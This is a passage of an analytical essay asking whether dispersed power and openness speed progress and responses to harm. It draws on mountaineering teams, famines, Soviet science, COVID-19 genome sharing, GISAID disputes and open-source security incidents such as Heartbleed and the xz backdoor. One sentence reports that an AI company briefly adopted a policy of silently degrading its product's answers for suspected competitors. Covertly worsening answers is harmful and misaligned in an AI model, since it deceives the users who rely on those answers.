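The effect of hierarchy depends on the team and the task. Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conflict within teams, and found more harm where members had different skills or where the ranking could change. Hierarchy did better when the task was ambiguous. In an emergency, a group of virologists, programmers and logistics experts therefore has good reason to stay fairly flat, but in the first confused days it may benefit from someone who decides what everybody should work on.

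Hierarchy can both help and harm a mountaineering team. *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) analysed records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. The pattern did not appear among solo climbers, so it probably comes from how teams work together rather than from how fit or daring climbers from particular countries are. In a separate study, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical culture to improve coordination but to make people share less information and feel less safe speaking up.

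Roberto (2015), in *What Happens to Hierarchical Teams in the Himalayas?*, doubts that reaching the summit should count as success, because many climbers die on the way down. In an earlier study of the May 1996 Everest disaster, Roberto argued that climbers kept quiet about the plans, the conditions and each other's health, partly because of status differences within the teams. Hierarchy seems to help a team reach a goal it has already chosen, but it also seems to make it harder for anyone to say that the team should turn back. Callaghan's theory requires groups in which people can both work towards a shared goal and say when to abandon it.

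These findings do not show how power affects a whole society. Fear could do far more damage in a state than in an experiment, because an official who contradicts a dictator may go to prison, while a student who contradicts a team leader risks only awkwardness. But a scientist whose superior rejects a good idea can often take it to another university or company, which a member of a three-person team cannot do. The Himalayan study also measured the values of a climber's country rather than how power is distributed there.

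Some comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. *Socio-Cultural Values Are Risk Factors for COVID-19-Related Mortality* reports fewer deaths in societies with traditional authorities. In *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, Güss and Tuason (2021) hypothesized that countries with steep hierarchies would have fewer coronavirus deaths. They also found that national income and body mass index predicted deaths, so hierarchy is not the only relevant difference between countries. Governments that punish people for reporting bad news may also report fewer deaths than occurred.

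### Secrecy and cherished errors

Arthur Kantrowitz, a former head of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy does to a state roughly what a domineering leader does to a team. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who believed that openness strengthens a democracy more than it strengthens the democracy's enemies. Kantrowitz accepted that a country should hide the positions of its submarines, but he criticized secrecy about technology during a long peacetime rivalry.

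Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a conference. In a secret project, only insiders can see it, so the outcome depends on who has more political strength. Secrecy therefore does little harm when a project makes a small, predictable advance, and much more when it attempts a large one that is bound to involve mistakes.

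The other part of the argument is that secrecy leads to corruption, because it allows people to hide waste and failure, and others imitate them when they see that it works. Corruption takes time to spread, and this is how Kantrowitz explains the success of secret research in the Second World War. The wartime organisations were new, and their members brought the habits of open science with them. Kantrowitz was convinced that the results would have been quite different if America had entered the war with a long-established system of secrecy.

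Kantrowitz took an example from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of America's National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes. The agency worried, among other things, that a handful of outside mathematicians might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed those countries' secret agencies would miss what a few open researchers could find, in which case the NSA might be missing things too.

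The essay contains few other concrete cases. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic commentary, notes this and asks why private companies, which also develop products in secret, do not fail in the way Kantrowitz expects governments to. A plausible answer is that a company that clings to its mistakes loses customers to competitors, even if outsiders never see its laboratory, while a classified weapon may go decades without facing a similar test.

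A reader who replied to the commentary argued that long-established secret agencies can make important discoveries, and that the NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of codebreaking, years before academics published it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is an even better example. In the early 1970s, its mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics invented it independently a few years later. GCHQ had kept secrets for half a century by then, so secrecy had clearly not stopped it from having original ideas. But it made little use of the invention, while internet commerce came to depend on the published version.

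Whether secrecy remains worthwhile depends largely on whether the harm it does keeps growing. Suppose secrecy gives a country an advantage of ten units a year. If the harm to that country starts at zero and rises by one unit every year, secrecy stops being worthwhile after ten years. If the harm stays at three units a year, secrecy is worthwhile indefinitely. Kantrowitz's argument requires the harm to grow, but the reader who cited the NSA saw no sign that agencies of its kind had become dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. Nobody seems to have measured whether the harm grows, and it would be hard to measure because the agencies' failures are secret too.

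Openness between states can also do harm. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describes Kristin Lord's argument that information about other countries' military capabilities may expose weakness and encourage the strong to attack. Bohr's claim is therefore best read as a judgement about whether openness does more good than harm, which could vary with the kind of information.

### Famines and the collapse of states

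The economist Amartya Sen provided evidence that concentrated power can stop a government from hearing bad news. He observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Elections give politicians a reason to prevent famine, and newspapers report where people are going hungry, so politicians can find out.

China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which Sen estimated killed close to 30 million people, shows what can happen without either. Local officials competed to report good harvests, and no newspaper could contradict them. According to Sen, at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. India was also poor, but its last great famine was in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence, and it has had none on that scale as a democracy.

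Sen claimed that democracy prevents famine, not that it solves hunger in general. Jean Drèze and Sen estimated in 1989 that ordinary deprivation killed more people in India every eight years than the famine had killed in China. A free press may do much less about chronic malnutrition because it makes a less dramatic story than famine. Critics have also pointed to food crises in democracies, such as the one in Niger in 2005. Whether these contradict Sen's claim depends partly on what counts as a famine and as a democracy.

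Sen's evidence is relevant to Callaghan's argument mainly because it concerns how quickly a society reacts. Governments have known for centuries how to relieve a famine, but they may lack an honest report or a reason to act on it. The same could be true when officials suppress the first reports of an outbreak. This evidence does not show that a free press helps a country discover things that nobody knows.

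Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues more broadly in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that societies become fragile as power and wealth concentrate. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which some people dominate others to control their labour and resources. In his account, as a Goliath's power and wealth concentrate, its elites compete for status, take more from everyone else and let institutions decay. A drought, an epidemic or an invasion that the society might once have survived can then bring it down.

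The mechanism is plausible but hard to test against the historical record. Historians have no direct measure of power in most ancient states, and inequality may be a result of decline as well as a cause. Large hierarchical states also conquered or absorbed many smaller and more equal societies, which would be surprising if concentrated power only weakened states. Finally, Kemp's thesis is about whether societies survive, and a fragile society can still be inventive.

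### Is dispersed power necessary for progress?

Callaghan's claim that dispersed power is necessary for technological progress goes further than this evidence supports, and the atomic bomb is a counterexample. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built it, kept most of the workers from knowing what they were making.

The project's history suggests that this secrecy made some of the work slower and more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of technicians at the Los Alamos laboratory who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them the purpose, they began to improve the methods themselves and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman also recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge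 stored material dangerously because nobody had told them how a chain reaction could start. These are one participant's stories, told decades later, and the technicians had also had more practice by the time they sped up. But the stories support the idea that sharing information helped, even though the project as a whole succeeded with very little sharing.

The Soviet Union is a harder case for Callaghan, because its concentration of power lasted for decades. The country tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in 1961. Spies had supplied the design of the first bomb, and American officials had published a general account of their project in 1945. But Soviet physicists worked out much of their hydrogen bomb themselves, and no other country had a crewed spacecraft for Soviet engineers to copy.

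The same government badly damaged its own biology research. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, won Stalin's support, and from 1948 Soviet institutes dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Physicists faced a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics, but the authorities cancelled the conference that was to launch it, reportedly because the bomb depended on both theories. Officials can hide a bad harvest or blame it on saboteurs, but they can't hide from a dictator that his bomb failed to explode, and the failure embarrasses him too. Concentrated power seems to do the least damage to research where failure is impossible to hide.

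In 1970 Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the country's leaders with the physicist Valentin Turchin and the historian Roy Medvedev. They warned that the Soviet Union was falling far behind in computing and productivity, and blamed restrictions on information and free discussion. Central planning and a lack of competition could also explain the lag, so their letter is informed opinion rather than proof. But it fits the suggestion that a government with concentrated power can complete the projects it chooses but struggles to keep a whole economy inventive.

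The newest counterexamples come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI, which does not publish its leading models, announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that certain quantities are too hard to compute with any reasonable number of additions and multiplications. A few companies with enormous computing power solved problems that an open, worldwide community of mathematicians had not solved in decades.

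The reply that the bomb's builders relied on published research also applies to the AI companies, because their models learn from mathematics that thousands of people have made public. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists "building on what others have discovered" among the things scientific progress depends on.

This reply supports open discovery better than it supports dispersed power. A single dominant company can read everything that universities publish. Its dominance could become a problem if it eventually left universities with little to publish, and the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski fears something of this kind. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that the universities whose research made modern AI possible can barely gain access to the most advanced systems. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that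 could silently worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models, then reversed it after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. It will take many years to learn whether such restrictions slow discovery, and for now the companies are producing results faster than anyone else.

Another reply is that solving famous problems is not the same as making progress in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. A proof that nobody understands may well be less useful for finding the next one. But mathematicians can study a proof once a company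 has published it, as OpenAI did with this one. Callaghan's theory also measures success by how quickly people solve problems, so its defenders cannot easily switch to measuring understanding when a closed company solves them quickly. And in an emergency, a vaccine that works is valuable even if nobody yet knows exactly why it does.

A defender could reply that power was never fully concentrated in these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other, the Soviet Union competed with America, and the Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb. Each organisation was hierarchical or secretive inside but had an outside rival that might overtake it, which may be an important reason they worked. But two or three giant rivals are very different from Callaghan's many actors with comparable power, so a defender who makes this reply gives up most of the original claim.

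Dispersed power is therefore helpful for solving problems under certain conditions, rather than necessary, though the danger that people abuse concentrated power is a separate concern. It probably helps most when people at the bottom or outside the organisation hold the information that matters, when nobody can easily check whether the leaders are right, and when the work lasts long enough to accumulate errors that people are reluctant to give up. It matters less when the goal is clear and failure is obvious. Even a domineering leader finds out about a mistake when a bomb fails to explode or proof-checking software rejects a proof. The early signs of an accident or an attack are rarely so clear, and junior people often see them first.

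## Did open sharing speed the response to disease outbreaks?

Past epidemics are a good test of the claim that open networks respond sooner to harm, because the people involved recorded the date of nearly every step. Callaghan proposed real-time research for this kind of emergency. Most epidemics are natural, but an engineered germ would test the response in much the same way.

### The first warnings from Wuhan

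On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor in Wuhan, suspected an infectious disease and reported that three members of one family had pneumonia of unknown cause. Three days later the city's health commission sent hospitals two internal notices about such cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, someone leaked each notice within minutes. Chinese journalists confirmed that the notices were genuine, and about 22 hours after the first notice went out, somebody posted a translated news story on ProMED, an open mailing list about outbreaks. The headquarters of the World Health Organization (WHO) first learned of the outbreak from that post.

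Official channels were much slower. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates, and a hospital official told the emergency doctor Ai Fen not to discuss the cases with anyone. The provincial health commission reportedly ordered genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy the ones they had. The city published no updates from 6 to 10 January, while its legislature met. The authorities did not confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January, 24 days after Zhang Jixian's report.

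Other countries needed the virus's genome, its full genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reports that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January and two more government laboratories had done so by 5 January, but that the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish it without permission. Yong-zhen Zhang's team in Shanghai also had the sequence by 5 January. On 11 January the Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted it for the team on virological.org, an open discussion site, and the government laboratories released their own sequences within about a day. The Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January, though it is not clear that publication was the reason.

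The Associated Press also reports that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. At that rate, it doubled about every four days and would have grown roughly fivefold in the nine days between the first government sequence and publication. A country that was ready to act would have gained a lot from having the sequence nine days earlier.

Secrecy was not the only cause of delay. On 28 December the virologist Lili Ren had submitted a nearly identical sequence to GenBank, an American database whose contents anyone can download. VOA News' *Chinese Researcher Submitted COVID Virus Sequence* explains that the submission lacked information that GenBank required. The staff asked for corrections, received none and deleted the entry on 16 January. The virologist Jesse Bloom told The San Juan Daily Star that anyone who looked at the sequence in December would have strongly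 suspected a new coronavirus. Apparently nobody with the expertise to recognise it looked. GenBank checks submissions so that researchers can trust the data, but someone also needs to notice when a submission is urgent.

### What the genome made faster

Scientists in Thailand had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand confirmed the case on 13 January, two days after the genome appeared. A test protocol from the Charité hospital in Berlin was on WHO's website within 15 days of the first report to WHO, according to *Implementation of a COVID-19 Genomic Surveillance Regional Network*. The German group had begun designing the test before the genome came out, using what scientists knew about related viruses.

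A published protocol does not help people who can't get the test. The American health agency CDC made its own test, which contained a faulty component, and regulators kept most other laboratories from using theirs until the end of February 2020. *China Confronts COVID 19* (Associated Press, 2021) found that secret deals with favoured firms crippled early testing in China.

Vaccine design was extraordinarily fast. Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* gives the early dates for the vaccine that the company developed with America's National Institutes of Health (NIH):

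| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists settle the design | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Large final trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US regulators authorise emergency use | 18 December | 342 |

The design took two of the 342 days. NIH explains that it was this quick partly because the same scientists were already working on a vaccine against MERS, a related disease, that targeted the same part of the virus. In 2017, researchers had published a way to hold that part in a stable shape, so the open genome saved time for people who already had most of a solution.

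Openness did much less for the later steps. The final trial gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. The main analysis counted 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of about 94 per cent. Researchers could have shortened the wait by enrolling more volunteers, but not by having more scientists read the genome. Governments saved months by paying factories to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

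Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States followed on 11 December. Governments can also speed up approval by accepting weaker evidence, as Russia did in August when it approved a vaccine before its large trial had begun. Distribution was even slower than approval. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, although scientists there had been able to read the virus's genome on the same day as everyone else.

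The record therefore supports a narrow version of the third claim. Open channels brought the warning to WHO sooner than official channels did, and the published genome let outside researchers start work within days. But governments with the same information acted at very different times. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, while many European countries took few strong measures until March.

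### Comparison with SARS

The SARS epidemic, caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind COVID-19, began in southern China in November 2002. China waited more than two months to report it to WHO, and scientists released the genome in April 2003, about five months after the first cases. For COVID-19, they released the genome five or six weeks after the first known symptoms. Sequencing had become much easier by then, so openness can explain only part of the improvement. *Fundamentals of genomic epidemiology* also credits scientists' greater willingness to share data before publishing a paper.

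The SARS outbreak infected 8,096 people, killed 774 and had ended by July 2003, without a vaccine. People with SARS mostly became infectious after they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had any symptoms. This difference probably mattered far more than how fast scientists shared their data.

WHO also organized its search for the cause of SARS by invitation. In March 2003 it brought about a dozen laboratories into a network whose members compared results every day on a private website, and within about a week some of them had identified a coronavirus. A small group that shares everything internally can evidently work very fast when its members have the right skills.

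### One large trial against many small ones

Many doctors tried treatments at once, but most of their trials were too small to show whether the treatments worked. Callaghan's theory, by contrast, suggests that thousands of doctors doing this would soon find an effective treatment.

A trial needs about 1,100 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a drug reduces the death rate from 25 to 20 per cent. With 20 patients in each group, the chance is about 6 per cent. A hundred trials of that size would enrol 4,000 patients, more than enough for one good trial, but their individual results would mostly reflect chance. Researchers could pool the results if the trials used the same doses and measured the same outcomes, but people who design trials separately often choose different ones.

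Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed 2,895 groups of patients in COVID-19 trials, each testing a treatment. Only about 5 per cent were in trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. Much of the effort was also duplicated. The news site STAT found in July 2020 that about one in six of some 1,200 trials tested the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine.

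In Britain, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University designed a single trial called RECOVERY and enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020. Hospital staff entered a few details online, a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug, and the researchers counted deaths within 28 days. About 175 hospitals took part. The country's chief medical officers urged doctors to enrol patients in national trials instead of trying unproven drugs on their own.

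By early June RECOVERY had found that hydroxychloroquine did not help. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 per cent of those given it died, compared with 41.4 per cent of those who were not. Patients who needed no extra oxygen got no benefit and may have fared worse. A small trial would probably have missed this difference. England's health service estimated in March 2021 that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and about a million worldwide.

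The RECOVERY trial also relied on thousands of staff and patients, and anyone could read its plan. But a few people decided which treatments to test, and only an independent committee saw the comparisons between treatments while the trial ran. If doctors had seen an early lead for one drug, possibly due to chance, many would have stopped assigning patients at random, and nobody would have learned whether the lead was real. Open collaboration lets outsiders use intermediate results, but in a clinical trial this can prevent a reliable final result.

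### Fast publication and bad papers

Nicholas Fraser and colleagues counted more than 125,000 scientific articles about COVID-19 within ten months of the first confirmed case. More than 30,000 were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Preprints made results available weeks or months earlier, including the RECOVERY trial's dexamethasone data, but they also let weak work spread.

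On 31 January 2020 a group posted a preprint suggesting that the new virus had suspicious similarities to HIV. Other scientists showed within hours that the similarities were meaningless, and the group withdrew it two days later. But a preprint from November 2020, which reported that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin reduced deaths by about 90 per cent, stayed online for eight months before a student, Jack Lawrence, found signs that some of the data were fabricated. By then other researchers had included it in reviews that favoured the drug.

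Peer review did not reliably prevent such failures. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine supposedly based on the records of 96,032 patients, supplied by a company called Surgisphere. WHO paused its trial of the drug three days later. More than a hundred researchers questioned the figures in an open letter, Surgisphere refused to let auditors see the full data, and three of the study's authors retracted it 13 days after publication. Open criticism had exposed a problem that closed data caused. A French study of just 36 patients, which had started much of the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine, appeared in a journal in March 2020 and was not retracted until December 2024.

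The average preprint was fairly reliable, and much of the harm came from a few bad papers that reached doctors and politicians before the corrections did. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, has listed more than 400 on COVID-19. That is well under 1 per cent of the literature, but journals retract only some of the papers that deserve it. Liam Brierley and colleagues compared early preprints with their later journal versions and found a distinct change in the conclusions of 17.2 per cent of COVID-19 abstracts, compared with 7.2 per cent of others. Most of these changes did not overturn the main finding.

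### GISAID, a commons with conditions

The genomes of later variants mostly went to GISAID, a database that grew out of a dispute about bird flu. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 virus to WHO's laboratories, because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID opened in 2008 as a compromise. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and promise not to pass the data on, while contributors keep their rights.

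These terms attracted a lot of data. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* reports that by June 2023 GISAID held over 15.8 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus from 216 countries and territories. GenBank, which lets people download data anonymously, has about half as many, so many contributors evidently prefer to share their data with conditions attached.

Genome sharing was often slower than real time. In Europe in the first half of 2020, the median time from taking a sample to publishing its genome was 40 days, and laboratories published only 8 per cent of genomes within two weeks, according to *Geographical and temporal distribution of SARS-CoV-2 clades in the WHO European Region*. South Africa shared what it knew about the Beta and Omicron variants within days. After the Omicron announcement, other countries banned travellers from southern Africa, which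 gave countries a reason to delay reporting new variants.

GISAID's conditions also give the people who run it a lot of power. In March 2023 it suspended the evolutionary biologist Florence Débarre and her co-authors, who had used data posted there in a report on the origin of COVID-19. It restored their access a day later as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). The following month the journal *Science* reported that researchers had lost access after criticising GISAID, but GISAID denied the connection, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

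The most consequential dispute concerns Nextstrain, a website that shows how viruses evolve and spread. On 1 October 2025 GISAID ended the data feed that Nextstrain had used since early 2020. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, explain that GISAID called the transfers a waste of resources and offered to run Nextstrain's software itself. The Nextstrain team replied that it changes its software continuously and wanted to keep its own analyses separate from other people's. The team still analyses GenBank's data every week, but many countries submit mainly to GISAID, so these analyses have large geographical gaps. In February 2026 the team said it did not expect the feed to return.

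GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends ending this feed and three others. It accuses one researcher of sharing login details, and the developer of a dashboard of letting anonymous users download data on more than 17 million viruses. All four researchers kept ordinary access.

If those accusations are true, GISAID had good reason to act, because contributors might leave if it did not enforce its terms. But it gave no such reason for cutting off Nextstrain, complaining instead that few people downloaded certain data packages. When one of the other developers appealed, the appeal went to GISAID's own compliance board. This commons is therefore weakened less by having conditions than by letting one organisation write them, judge who has broken them and cut off a service that health agencies everywhere rely on.

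### Bird flu in American cattle

H5N1 again became a test of data sharing in March 2024, when the US Department of Agriculture announced it had found the virus in dairy cows. On 21 April the department released more than 200 raw sequences, but without the samples' collection dates or states. Outside scientists assembled the genomes anyway. By early May they had concluded that the virus had probably passed from birds to cattle once, around the end of 2023, and had been spreading for months. Without dates and places, they could not trace how it moved between farms, which officials most needed to know.

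Data on human cases came out faster at first. CDC published the genome of the virus from an infected Texas dairy worker within days. But in January 2025 the new administration paused communications from federal health agencies, and CDC held back studies of bird flu from its weekly bulletin. One, published in February, reported that 3 of 150 cattle vets had antibodies to the virus, although none had noticed an infection.

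In both periods, collecting samples was a larger problem than sharing data, and an open database is of little use when people have good reasons not to take samples. Many farmers did not want their herds tested because a positive result could cost them money, and the government did not order nationwide testing of milk until December 2024.

### A bargain that countries have not finished

WHO's members tried to address such incentives in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted on 20 May 2025. Its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system would have countries quickly share dangerous germs and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and medicines for WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that share. This commitment covers distribution, which open sharing of the COVID-19 genome did least to improve.

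The members left the details to an annex that they have not yet agreed on, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival proposals from the African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts and existing databases, but they differ on who should hold the data, on what terms people may share it, and when a company that uses it should owe something in return. That obligation would be hard to enforce if downloads were completely anonymous, because nobody would know which companies had used a sequence.

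Think Global Health argues that the negotiators have wrongly assumed that databases will stay accessible in an emergency. It proposes that WHO run a database with open but traceable access. That would make the system less dependent on GISAID, but it would require countries to trust WHO, which the United States left in January 2026.

WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that, after another round of talks in November 2026, member states reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027. The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt it. For now, a country that discovers a dangerous new virus must report it to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it, but has no guarantee of receiving the vaccine that others make from its data.

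## Does open collaboration fix software flaws before attackers use them?

Software is the best-measured test of whether open networks respond sooner to harm, because people record when a programmer introduced a flaw, when someone repaired it and when the first known attack happened. Unlike most epidemics, it also involves human attackers.

Software is open source if anyone may read, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write. Each project has maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, is open source, and so are thousands of small components that companies build into their own products.

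A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's password. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, but it protects only the people who install it. In 2017 attackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a vulnerability in the open-source program Apache Struts. The program's maintainers had released a patch two months before the break-in, but Equifax had not installed it on the system the attackers entered.

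Most professional vulnerability researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means privately reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and publishing it later. The traditional deadline is 90 days. The private period gives defenders a head start, and the deadline pressures companies that might otherwise ignore the report. So even a project that publishes all its code keeps its unfixed vulnerabilities secret for a while.

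### Do many readers find flaws quickly?

The best-known argument for open source comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read the code and use the program, any problem will be obvious to one of them, which is the scale effect applied to software.

The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A programmer had added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the message back. The request also states the message's length, but the new code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the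 server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

One maintainer reviewed the change and missed the mistake. OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012, and nobody reported the problem until the spring of 2014, when a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. By then about half a million websites were vulnerable.

Anyone could have read the faulty lines during those two years, but very few people had a reason to. OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations at the time and had one full-time developer. Similarly, only a few people in the large InnoCentive crowd worked on a typical problem.

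Attackers and website operators both acted quickly after the Heartbleed flaw was announced. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of earlier attacks in the network traffic they examined, but saw the first attack within 22 hours of the announcement. Most popular websites installed the patch within days, though about 3 per cent of the million most popular sites were still vulnerable two months later.

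Heartbleed did not go unfixed for unusually long. In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and co-authors estimated how long vulnerabilities had existed in large open-source projects before somebody fixed them. They used each project's public history to estimate when programmers wrote the faulty lines. The date is often uncertain for a single flaw, but the errors largely cancel out over thousands. Vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Google's Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL.

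The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that an old flaw was about as likely to disappear in the coming year as a new one. With an average lifetime of four years, that chance is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22 per cent, and one flaw in twelve lasts longer than ten years. If having many readers made flaws easy to find, most would probably disappear soon after release.

The estimate leaves out mistakes that reviewers catch before the code enters the project, so these figures understate how well open review works. It also leaves out flaws that are still undiscovered, so the true average lifetime is longer.

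Closed software has old flaws too. In 2020 the security company Check Point found one that had been in Microsoft's Windows server software for 17 years. Openness may matter more for fixing flaws than for finding them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other organisations' products, compared how long those organisations took to fix the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. But only 25 of the reports were about Linux, and large companies pay many of its developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about small projects that depend on one volunteer.

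### The xz backdoor

Open participation also lets attackers join a project. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it alone for years, without pay. In 2022, several strangers complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should share control. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending in useful patches, gradually took over much of the work and gained the right to publish new versions. The complaints may have been part of a plan to give Jia Tan control. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

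In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions that contained a backdoor. The backdoor let whoever held a secret key get into affected machines through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely.

Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, noticed that failed logins on a test machine were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the backdoor and published his analysis on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), adding that he was not a security researcher. He found the backdoor before the affected versions had spread much beyond pre-release editions of Linux.

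Reading the public code would probably not have revealed the attack. Jia Tan disguised most of the backdoor as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged versions that Linux distributors download. But Raymond's argument covers users as well as people who read the code, and a user, Freund, noticed that something was wrong. He could then trace the problem through several programs written by other people because their code was public. With closed software, he could only have reported the slow logins to the manufacturer.

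The response was fast and involved many people. Freund first warned the Linux distributor Debian and a private list of distributors. By the time he went public, one colleague had isolated the malicious code and another had written a program to detect it. Less than three weeks later, Solar Designer (2024) told the mailing list where Freund had published his warning that the developers of SSH had written a replacement for the feature through which the backdoor had reached their program. They had also acted on Freund's suggestion for exposing less code to attackers.

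It is hard to know how much credit openness deserves. A stranger gained control of an important component because the project was open and short of help. The backdoor was noticed because it slowed logins, and a more efficient one might have been missed. Outsiders analysed the problem very quickly once one of them had spotted it, but spotting it depended heavily on luck. Nobody knows how many backdoors remain undetected in open or closed software.

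### Project Glasswing

AI models can now do much of the work of reading code for flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes two in open-source projects. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

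These examples are evidence against the idea that human readers had made such flaws easy to find. They also suggest that Raymond was partly right that the number of readers matters, because the projects lacked careful readers with enough time to review all the code.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public, because the same skill would help attackers. It gave early access through Project Glasswing to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Maintainers were already struggling with AI-generated reports. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help them cope.

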